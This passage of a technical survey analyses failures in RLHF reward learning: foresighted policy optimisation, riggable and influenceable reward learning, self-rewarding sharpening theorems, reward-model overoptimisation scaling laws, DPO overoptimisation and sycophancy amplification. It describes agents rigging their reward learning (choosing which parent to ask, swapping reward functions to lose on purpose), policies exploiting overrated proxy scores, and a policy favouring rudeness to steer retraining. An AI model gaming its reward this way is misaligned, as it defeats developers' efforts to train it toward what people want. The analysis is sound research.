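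Gauthier and colleagues describe how training without the steering term can fail even when the reward model keeps learning from new labels. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. By the time retraining has corrected those scores, the policy has moved on to other overrated answers. They call the result "alignment collapse".

The paper proves a version of this for a linear reward model whose policy always picks the best answer under the current weights. Every answer lies on a line set by the reward model's initial weights. All the labels come from points on that line, so retraining can change how far along it the policy goes but not the line's direction. Under some conditions on the settings, the process stops beyond the best point on the line.

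### A correction simple enough to use

The exact steering term requires an inverse Hessian, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify it. They treat the Hessian as the identity matrix, replace the average gradient g with the answer's own reward gradient, and use the current reward model in place of a fully retrained one. What remains is:

```
correction(y)  =  −( r(y) − U(y) )  ×  ‖∇r(y)‖²
```

Suppose the reward model gives an answer 8 when its true reward is 5, an error of 3. If the squared gradient is 2 and the correction has a weight of 0.5, the effective reward is 8 − 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 5. An equally good answer with the same squared gradient that the reward model underrates at 4 also ends up at 5, so training no longer favours the overrated one. The corrected scores match the true reward only because 0.5 × 2 = 1. With a weight of 1, the overrated answer would drop to 2 and the underrated one would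 rise to 6.

The formula includes the true reward, which is unknown, so Gauthier and colleagues estimate the correction from how much an answer's score changes between two successive versions of the reward model. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on the overrated answer lowers its score by about 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6. The drop indicates that the score was too high, and its size is proportional to the correction. In practice, the two versions differ because of training on other answers, so the estimate is rougher. The method, with either form of the correction, is called *foresighted policy optimisation*.

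### Experiments with the correction

In the main toy experiment, an "answer" is a point in ten-dimensional space. The true reward is a narrow peak of height 10, and the reward model is a small neural network that trains on the 50 most recent samples. Without the correction, the policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away, but it settled at the peak with the correction, which was calculated from the true reward. The pattern held across five random seeds.

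Two simpler changes also helped. Enlarging the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units each largely removed the problem, and continuing to train it on all past samples brought the uncorrected policy close to the peak. Increasing the stored samples to 500 did not reliably help. The failure in this toy example therefore depends on a reward model that is too small or forgets earlier samples, and developers can address both without changing how they train the policy.

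The language model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. For each of 500 prompts, the model wrote eight answers of up to 32 tokens, and the pipeline trained it on the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. In place of people, a frozen copy of the same model served as the "oracle" that provided the preference labels, preferring whichever answer it assigned a higher probability.

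Gauthier and colleagues then tested the trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often invite false answers. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without labels showing which model wrote each one.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction from the oracle against no correction | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Oracle-free correction against no correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
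| Correction from the oracle against oracle-free | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% result is clearly more than chance, but the corrected run had more information. It consulted the oracle about all eight candidates before choosing one, whereas the uncorrected run used the oracle only to label the chosen answer. Some of the improvement may come from those extra judgements. A fairer comparison would give the uncorrected run the same number of oracle judgements to train its reward model.

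Developers could use only the oracle-free version in practice, and the evidence for it is weak. Counting ties as half a win reduces its win rate to 52.5%. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. Each kind of training was run only once. The estimate itself seems to work, since it matched the oracle about 93% of the time on whether the reward model was overconfident in an answer.

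The three trained models are compared only with each other, not with the original Llama model, so the corrected runs may have improved its truthfulness or only damaged it less. Some published examples suggest that the oracle-based correction made the model more evasive. Asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the uncorrected model correctly answered that none do, while the oracle-corrected model replied that it could not provide information. A judge that punishes false statements may reward such refusals on other questions. All three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge.

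The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points during a toy run, and it failed at all of them. Ignoring the Hessian still gave nearly the same direction for the correction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical. That may not hold for a large reward model, and the Llama experiment trained only the reward model's final layer.

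### Riggable and influenceable learning

Gauthier and colleagues want the policy to take account of its effect on the reward model. An earlier paper treats the same ability as a danger. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. They define two properties that the learning process should have:

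- It is *uninfluenceable* if it only discovers facts about the world, and those facts determine the right reward function whatever the agent does.
- It is *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour cannot change the reward function that it should expect to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. Otherwise the process is *riggable*.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold. In the paper's example, a child who will become a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to choose, and the first answer is final. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor's.

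| What the parents would say | The child's learning process | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each says banker or doctor at random, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Can change the answer, but not its odds |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Riggable | Decides the career |

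In the last case, a child who knows what each parent will say asks the mother, because her answer leads to the larger reward. The child would do so even if asking her reduced the reward by 1 point under both reward functions, because it would expect 10 − 1 = 9 from the mother's answer and 1 from the father's. Yet asking the father would then be better under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of certain loss, either with its original reward functions or after a suitable relabelling of them.

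An unriggable process can go wrong too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose to swap them, because it will then be rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

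They also trained agents on the career problem in a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father nearby and the mother farther away. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. By staying uncertain, it could count half the banker's reward, so it went straight to the money and expected 4.9, although its true reward was −0.1. When the parents' answers were random and independent, it asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2, but its true reward was 2.45 if the mother's answer is taken as correct.

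One remedy is to define the reward by what the agent would have learned under some fixed default behaviour. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother, so the correct reward depended on what she would say. An agent trained this way went straight for the stethoscope when both parents would have said "doctor", and earned 0.9. The agent can no longer gain by changing whom it asks, but it has to work out what would have happened under the default.

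### Whether foresight helps or harms

In both papers, the agent's objective is to maximise its score under the reward function that learning eventually produces, and its behaviour affects that function. A policy that followed the exact steering term would therefore have the same motive as the child who asks the mother. The papers conflict unless something prevents the policy from gaining by influencing the reward model.

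Accurate labels can do so. In the career example, the label depends on whom the child asks. In Gauthier and colleagues' model, the labeller reports the one true reward for each answer, so the policy can determine which answers are labelled but can't change their labels.

Suppose the reward model also includes a constant that training can adjust freely, like the intercept in a linear regression. Fitting the reward model by least squares then makes its errors average to zero over the policy's answers. The policy's average score after retraining therefore equals its average true reward, even if the reward model scores individual answers wrongly. In this case, a policy with the foresight to maximise its average score after retraining also maximises its average true reward, which is what developers want.

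Without that constant, foresight can be harmful even when every label is correct. Suppose a reward model sees only an answer's tone. It scores polite answers +w and rude answers −w, and retraining chooses the w that minimises the squared error. The true reward is 1 for a polite answer and −10 for a rude one. If the policy is always polite, w is 1. These are the rewards at that point, with a weight of 1 on both corrections:

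| Answer | True reward | Score | With the simplified correction | With the exact steering term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rude | −10 | −1 | −10 | 8 |

The exact term favours rudeness because the terrible labels given to rude answers would raise w, and with it the score of every polite answer. A policy trained on the plain score would have stayed polite. If 20% of answers are rude, w rises to 2.8 and the average score rises from 1 to 1.68, while the average true reward falls from 1 to −1.2. Ignoring the KL penalty, this is close to the highest average score the policy can reach.

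The simplified correction doesn't have this problem, because it counts only an answer's effect on its own score. It always lowers the reward of an overrated answer and raises that of an underrated one. Gauthier and colleagues present it as an approximation to the missing term, but in this example it has the opposite sign to that term, which makes it safer. Their ten-dimensional toy problem could hardly have revealed the difference, because the policy's answers there are nearly identical at any moment, so an answer's own gradient is almost the same as the average.

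The simplified correction is therefore compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning if the labels are accurate. It pulls each score towards its label, so if a labeller overrates flattering answers, it pulls their scores towards values that are too high.

The same reasoning suggests what would happen if the labels were the policy's own judgements, although this is an inference, because Gauthier and colleagues leave self-rewarding models to future work. Suppose an answer scores 8 and the policy also values it at 8, but people would value it at 5. The correction is then zero. If the policy values it at 9 instead, the effective reward in the earlier example rises to 8 + 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 9, further from what people want. Foresight would make the score agree with the policy's opinion of its own answers. If the judge were updated, the policy could also gain by changing that opinion. Freezing the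 judge would prevent this but would not correct the judge's mistakes.

SAIL offers some indirect evidence that the source of the labels matters. In tests on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, training could become unstable and performance could fall when more than 30% of the mixture were new answers that the policy had labelled itself. When the frozen reward model labelled the new answers instead, including a larger share of them generally improved the results.

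## What has been proved about training on one's own confidence

Two theorems from early 2026 cover the case in which every label comes from the policy. Both describe *sharpening*, which moves probability onto answers the model already favoured. One, by He and colleagues, shows that training on majority votes drives a policy towards whichever answer it gave most often at the start, even if that answer is wrong. The other, in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model, but only in the sense that the model becomes confident in its answers. The theorem does not cover whether those answers are correct, so the two results are consistent.

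### Where majority votes lead

For a single prompt, let p be the probability that the policy gives its most common answer. Majority voting rewards only that answer, so a full update, which reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, multiplies its probability by e^(1/beta) and rescales:

```
new p  =  p × e^(1/beta)  /  ( p × e^(1/beta)  +  1 − p )
```

Suppose beta is 1, the most common answer has a share of 0.40, and the other answers together have 0.60. The first update raises the most common answer's share to 1.087 / (1.087 + 0.6) = 0.64. If each updated policy then serves as the reference model for the next update, the share rises to 0.83 and then 0.93. The formula gives the same results whether or not the answer is right.

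In the limit, the policy gives only its initial majority answer. The solution methods that lead to that answer keep their original proportions, so if the policy used one three times as often as another, it still does.

This can raise a benchmark score a lot without the model finding any new answers. Suppose a test has ten problems. On six of them, the most common answer is correct and has a share of 0.50. On the other four, the most common answer is wrong and the correct one has a share of 0.20. Accuracy starts at 38% and ends at 60%, which is what a majority vote would have scored before training. The model also stops getting the four hard problems right, as it occasionally did before. However, the theorem treats each prompt separately, while real training uses one network for all of them, so practice on one problem can change the answer to another, as He and colleagues observed.

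### The assumptions and the rate

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its share. To check these assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer stayed the same, and its share rose from 7–15% to above 98% in 50 steps.

Their usual runs draw only eight samples per vote. If two answers have true shares of 0.60 and 0.40, the less likely one wins outright in 17% of votes, and another 23% are ties. Early in training, the vote could therefore favor either of two close answers, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

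The theorem also states that the shortfall, 1 − p, shrinks geometrically by a factor of e^(−1/beta), which is 0.37 when beta is 1. In the example above, full updates take the shortfall from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17 and 0.07, which are factors of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41. Even full updates reach the stated rate only as p approaches 1. One line of the proof also uses this limiting rate as a bound on earlier steps, which these figures contradict. The shortfall still converges to zero, but at a slower rate than stated.

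In practice, each gradient step covers only part of the distance to the optimum. If it covers 10%, the first step raises the share from 0.40 to 0.42 instead of 0.64, and the convergence factor near the limit is 0.94. Convergence is still geometric if the fraction covered stays above a fixed minimum. The proof assumes this, but the theorem as stated requires only that the share keep rising, which doesn't guarantee convergence to the limit. For example, a share that starts at 0.40 and rises by 0.10, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on never gets past 0.60.

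The result also depends on replacing the reference model after each update. If the reference model is frozen, the optimum stays the same as long as the majority answer does, so the share in the example would stay at 0.64. Freezing the reference model does little to limit the share when beta is small. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal share is already above 0.9999. The default runs by He and colleagues used no KL penalty, so e^(−1/beta) can't be used to predict how quickly those runs should converge.

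### Other confidence rewards

He et al. conclude that all rewards based on a model's own confidence sharpen its initial distribution. They prove this only for majority-vote rewards. For most of the others, they sketch a proof that relies on more probable answers always receiving higher rewards.

That premise fails for at least one reward on their list, the average log-probability per token. A 10-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 is about 4,000 times as probable as a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, but the longer answer has the higher average. Training on this average can therefore favour long, predictable text that the model would rarely generate over the model's most probable answer. The sketch leaves out self-certainty, the reward that Zhao and colleagues used in Intuitor, because high self-certainty doesn't mean that the answer is probable.

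### A guarantee that the model will be confident

Fu and colleagues use the log of the policy's own probability as the reward:

```
r_t(y | x)  =  log π_t(y | x)
```

In each round, the policy generates pairs of answers, and a DPO-style loss fits the difference in their implicit rewards to the difference in their log-probabilities. The new policy then supplies the next round's reward.

Their main quantity is the *policy condition number*, κ, which is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely complete answer. If that probability is 0.5 for every prompt, κ is 2. κ grows quickly with answer length. If the most likely answer to every prompt has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.005, and κ is about 194. With 500 tokens, κ would be about 10^23.

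The first theorem gives a lower bound on how often a single round fails. Some problems are hard enough that any self-rewarding algorithm fails at least this often:

```
failure rate  ≳  √( κ_0 × log|Π| / n )
```

κ_0 describes the starting model, n is the number of training samples, and |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. The symbol ≳ omits constants and logarithmic factors. If we set those and log|Π| to 1, a κ_0 of 194 with 19,400 samples gives a failure rate of 10%. Reducing it to 1% would take 100 times as many samples.

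"Failure" means that the trained model gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less. The paper calls this answer "optimal", but its definition uses no outside standard. A model can therefore succeed by giving a false answer a probability of 0.99, and it fails if it spreads its probability evenly over ten good poems.

The threshold of one half comes from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Suppose a model starts an answer with "A" 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. It starts with "B" 60% of the time and then chooses among three equally likely endings. Greedy decoding picks "B" and produces an answer with a probability of 0.2, missing the answer with a probability of 0.4. This can't happen when the most likely answer has more than half the probability. Fu and colleagues describe the missed answer as the better one, but that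 follows only if the more likely answer is better.

### What repetition adds to the guarantee

The second theorem covers T rounds with n new samples in each. It gives an upper bound on how often the final model's favourite has a probability of 1 − δ or less:

```
failure rate  ≲  1 / ( γ × δ × √n )  ×  [ 1/√c  +  √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]
```

The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up, and c is the favourite's lowest probability on any prompt in any round. The theorem assumes that both are positive, that the set of available models includes the ideal update, and that beta is no larger than about 1/√n. The error falls with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of samples halves it. The second term in the brackets depends on the starting model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which is the basis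 for the claim that self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

The proof gets there by bounding κ from one round to the next:

```
κ_t  ≤  M  +  K × √κ_(t−1)
```

The square root reduces a large κ quickly. For example, if M = 2 and K = 1, a κ of 194 falls to 15.9, then 6.0, 4.4 and 4.1, approaching 4. A map that shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction.

However, the constants still depend on the starting model. Because c also covers round 0, the starting model gives its favourite a probability of at least c on every prompt, so κ_0 is at most 1/c and √κ_0 is at most 1/√c. The term that fades is therefore never larger than the permanent term, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. In the 50-token example, c is at most 1/194, so the permanent term is at least 13.9, which equals √κ_0. The formula for the number of rounds needed for the starting model's influence to fade gives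 zero or a negative number.

The contraction has the same problem. In the proof, M equals 1 + 1/c, which is at least 195 in this example, so the inequality doesn't show that a κ of 194 falls. Defining c over only the later rounds would avoid this, but the theorem would then assume much of the confidence it is supposed to prove.

Fu and colleagues also apply the analysis to linear softmax models, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. They acknowledge that extending the guarantees to transformers, the architecture of current language models, is an open problem.

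### The dynamics behind both results

The exact update is easier to interpret than the bound. When the reward is the log-probability and the current policy is the reference model, the optimal update raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/beta and rescales the results to sum to 1. If beta is 1, this squares each probability, so 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. A second round gives 0.84 and 0.16.

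| Share of the favourite, beta = 1 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Log-probability reward | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.998 |

Voting multiplies the favourite's odds by the same factor each round. The log-probability reward squares them, so it starts more slowly and then speeds up. The theorem requires a much smaller beta than the one that squares the odds. With 10,000 samples, beta is about 0.01, so one exact update raises the odds to the power of 101 and turns a lead of 0.60 to 0.40 into near-certainty.

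Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. The proof in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* reflects this, because it bounds the probability that the new policy gives to the previous round's most likely response. Whenever that probability is above one half, the same response is also the new policy's most likely one. On those prompts, the guarantee amounts to the model keeping its most likely response and giving it a higher probability.

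The two rewards can still lead to opposite answers, because voting counts final answers and the log-probability reward scores exact wordings. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in six wordings, each with a probability of 0.10, and a wrong answer in one wording with a probability of 0.40. Voting raises the correct answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.80. The log-probability reward lowers it to 0.27 and then to 0.02, because the wrong answer has the most likely wording. This reward therefore puts an answer with many possible wordings at a disadvantage, even when the model assigns it most of the probability.

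Both analyses treat the reward as constant within each update, so neither includes the steering term from the nested formulation.

### When sharpening helps

In an earlier analysis, *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang and Block (2024) treat sharpening as useful. They observe that models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. A model could find good answers by writing many and choosing the best, but doing this for every question takes a lot of computation. Training the model on its own choices makes good answers likely on the first attempt.

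Huang and Block compare two ways of training a model on its own confidence: supervised fine-tuning and a method based on RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning does as well as any method can in the worst case, provided that the starting model has enough *coverage*, meaning that it already gives good answers a reasonable probability. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has only an 8% chance of appearing among eight samples, and a 63% chance among 100. If it never appears, the model can't select it. They find that the RLHF-based method can avoid the need for coverage by exploring during training. Their analysis covers a single round of self-improvement, and Fu and colleagues built on it to study repeated rounds.

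The difference between recognising and producing good answers is often called the *generation-verification gap*. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right and, when judging them, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are then right (0.16 out of 0.32), so training on them could raise accuracy from 20% to about 50%. If it instead accepted 60% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, only 16% of the accepted answers would be right, and training on them would make the model worse. Whether training helps therefore depends on how well the judge separates this model's right answers from its wrong ones, and high agreement with people on other models' answers doesn't establish that.

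Repeating the procedure helps only if the judge can reject wrong answers that it accepted in the first round. If its errors are random, a second round raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, the second round removes none of them and accuracy stays at 50%.

On some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than producing one because checking is mechanical. Examples from He and colleagues include running a program against tests and checking a formal proof with software. In Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, finding a solution takes a search, while checking one takes a single calculation. In these cases, a program can serve as an external check. By contrast, a model judging its own medical advice may need the same knowledge it lacked when writing it.

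*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account of self-checking, describing it as fragile. It cites findings that revising one's own text stops helping after a few attempts and that models often fail to fix an error even when told where it is. These findings concern revision more than preference training, but they are a reason not to assume that a gap exists.

### A loop with a shrinking outside signal

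In practice, training on a model's own output usually includes some outside information as well. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, analyse how much of it a loop needs. In their simplest model, each new model is a mixture of a fixed outside distribution P and the previous model Q:

```
Q_(t+1)  =  w_t × P  +  (1 − w_t) × Q_t
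```

The weight w_t is the outside share in round t. After each round, the difference between the model and P is (1 − w_t) times what it was. The part of the original difference that remains is therefore the product of these factors:

| Outside share in successive rounds | Remaining after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 9% | 1% | 0 |
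| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A shrinking outside share can still correct the model completely, as the second row shows. Zenil and colleagues use this to reject the stronger claim that the share must stay above some fixed minimum. The correction is complete if the shares add up to infinity, but if they shrink too fast for that, part of the original error is permanent.

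The formula assumes that the outside distribution is correct and never changes, and that each model reproduces the mixture exactly. But real training uses finite samples. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples, and a model that copies the sample's frequencies would then never produce it unless the outside data reintroduced it.

The formula also assumes that without outside data the model simply copies itself. Zenil and colleagues point out that a perfect copy is no better than the original. Self-scoring does change the model, so the outside data have to counteract sharpening. For example, a correct answer might start with a share of 0.40 and a wrong one with 0.60. In each round, the log-probability reward first squares and rescales the shares, and then outside data that always favour the correct answer make up a tenth of the mixture. The correct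 answer's share falls and settles at about 0.11. With a quarter of outside data in each round, it rises above 0.99 within five rounds. A constant 10% would have been enough in the copying model, so developers can't use that model's result to determine how much human data a self-rewarding loop needs.

### From log-probability to a prompted judge

Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models grade answers by following a written prompt, not by using each answer's probability as its grade. Fu and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of that method's success, but call their own reward "stylized". They defend this reward partly by citing evidence that raw log-probabilities can outperform trained reward models on reasoning tasks. The analysis by He and colleagues explicitly excludes general self-rewarding methods.

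The difference matters because a prompted judge can prefer an answer that the policy seldom writes. Suppose the policy gives a vague answer with probability 0.60 and a precise one with probability 0.40, and as judge it scores them 0.6 and 1.0. With beta at 1, one full update makes the two about equally likely, and a second raises the precise answer to 0.60. A log-probability reward could not have reversed their order. But a prompted judge can also turn the policy away from a correct answer it already favours, so the theorems prove neither that prompted self-rewarding collapses nor that it works.

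He and colleagues found some evidence of the difference on Countdown, where two small Qwen3 models learned more when the reward came from prompting them to check their own solutions than when it was their average log-probability. The base version of the smaller model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. Countdown favours self-judging because checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic.

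DICE's implicit reward depends on how training has changed an answer's probability, so it also differs from a plain log-probability. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, an exact update repeats the last change. For example, if training on outside labels moved the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, the next two rounds would move them to 4:1 and then 8:1.

Developers can measure how closely a prompted judge resembles a log-probability reward by ranking the same set of answers by the judge's grade and by their probability under the policy. If the two rankings nearly match, the judge is mostly rewarding what the policy already prefers, and the sharpening results are a reasonable guide to what training will do. If they differ, the outcome depends on whether the judge is right where it disagrees with the policy, and developers need labels from outside the loop to find out.

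## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Collecting human labels for every checkpoint of every run costs too much, so some researchers use a large "gold" reward model, or a formula, in place of human raters. They label preference pairs with the gold reward, train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels, and train the policy on the proxy's scores. They can then compare the proxy and gold scores throughout training.

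### What the gold model stands in for

Gao, who introduced this design for language models, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. The proxies were deliberately made smaller because, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a small model imitating a much larger one resembles the real problem, in which a large reward model imitates human judgement.

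The gold model makes mistakes too. One test question is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked an irrelevant sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. But from 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes letting in water and causing damage, which scored 0.55, higher than the right answer. The experiment counts the pothole answer as an improvement because it measures how far a policy departs from the gold model, so it can't detect faults that the gold model shares with the proxy.

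### Frozen reward models

Gao optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With either method, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold scores:

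```
best-of-n sampling:      gold score  =  d × ( a − b × d )
reinforcement learning:  gold score  =  d × ( a − b × log d )
```

The coefficient a sets how quickly the score rises at first, and b sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. If a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.2 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when d is about 7.4. These numbers are invented, but they match the pattern in the experiments, where reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence and reached a higher peak.

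Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy lost less to over-optimisation. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference. The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only kept the policy from moving further, much as ending the run early would have. Gao cautions that this result may depend on the training settings.

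Gao's leading hypothesis is that the gold score falls because the policy reaches answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but not at the lengths that an optimised policy produces. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and for noise, so the true reward would still rise, but only half as much as the proxy score.

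Gao found no simple formula for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model answers as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and prove an upper limit on the average gain:

```
true gain  ≤  σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )
```

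K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 0.01 and K is large, increasing M from 10,000 to a million raises the maximum gain by only 37%, from 3.3σ to 4.5σ.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt rather than training a policy, which excludes the unfamiliar answers that a trained policy can discover.

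The proof also assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on earlier labels. Retraining on the policy's latest answers breaks that assumption, because earlier labels have shaped those answers. Each comparison may therefore provide more information than the formula allows.

### DPO and similar losses

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two losses that use the same implicit reward margin. IPO pulls the margin towards a fixed target, and SLiC stops increasing it beyond a threshold. They tried seven values of beta for each loss.

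These experiments measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, which is not a true reward in the strict sense. For all three losses, this win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the curves well, but a simple quadratic in d did about as well. With a weak KL constraint, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

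Correcting for length did not prevent the decline. The decline also did not show up in the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ordering preference pairs was almost unrelated to the win rate, so a developer who watched only that accuracy would not have known when to stop training.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem partly to how little the data constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains one label preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B have equal log-ratios. If the reference model gives all three answers equal probability, a policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B reaches that minimum. So does a policy that puts nearly all its probability on C, which appears in no comparison, and splits the rest evenly between A and B. Real datasets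 cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so a policy can shift probability to many answers that were never compared.

### A small tilt in the labels

So far, the labels have been correct by definition, and the faults have come from learning or optimising the reward. Labels can also be biased. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens when annotators slightly prefer answers that agree with a user's false belief.

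Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by the exponential of that difference divided by beta. If the starting model agrees with the false belief in 20% of its answers, and all answers of each kind have the same reward, the results are:

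| Beta | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

Every row uses the same labels, so a bias too slight to notice in a sample of annotations can dominate the trained model's behaviour. The effect is much weaker if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, because training has little agreement to amplify.

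Under weak optimisation, whether the model moves towards agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds of annotators' choices, not just on how often they choose agreement. For example, if the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of winning in nine out of ten pairs and a 1% chance in the tenth, perhaps because the false belief there is dangerous, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction on average. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter most, and a few persuasive agreeing answers could move the model back towards agreement.

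To measure how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken opinion. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n increased, best-of-n sampling made sycophantic answers more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The difference in average scores therefore predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. Because the correct answers were known, the researchers could check for sycophancy without relying on another reward model.

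The analysis also gives a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the tilt and keep agreement at 20% for every beta. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way. Doing so requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy could learn to evade it.

They think their results support replacing human feedback with explicit rules or model-based oversight, but that would help only if the replacement lacked the same bias. Olmo 3's sycophantic agreement also rose after preference training, even though no human had labelled its delta-learning pairs.

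### Retraining the reward model each round

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers should correct the scores that the policy has learned to exploit. Under Gao's formula, splitting training over the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the gold score by b × d × log k. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 7.4 from 1.48 to about 3.5. This prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances add up across rounds, neither of which Gao tested.

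Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and most of the proxies had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, a new proxy learned from the labels, and the policy trained on the proxy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds and varied three choices:

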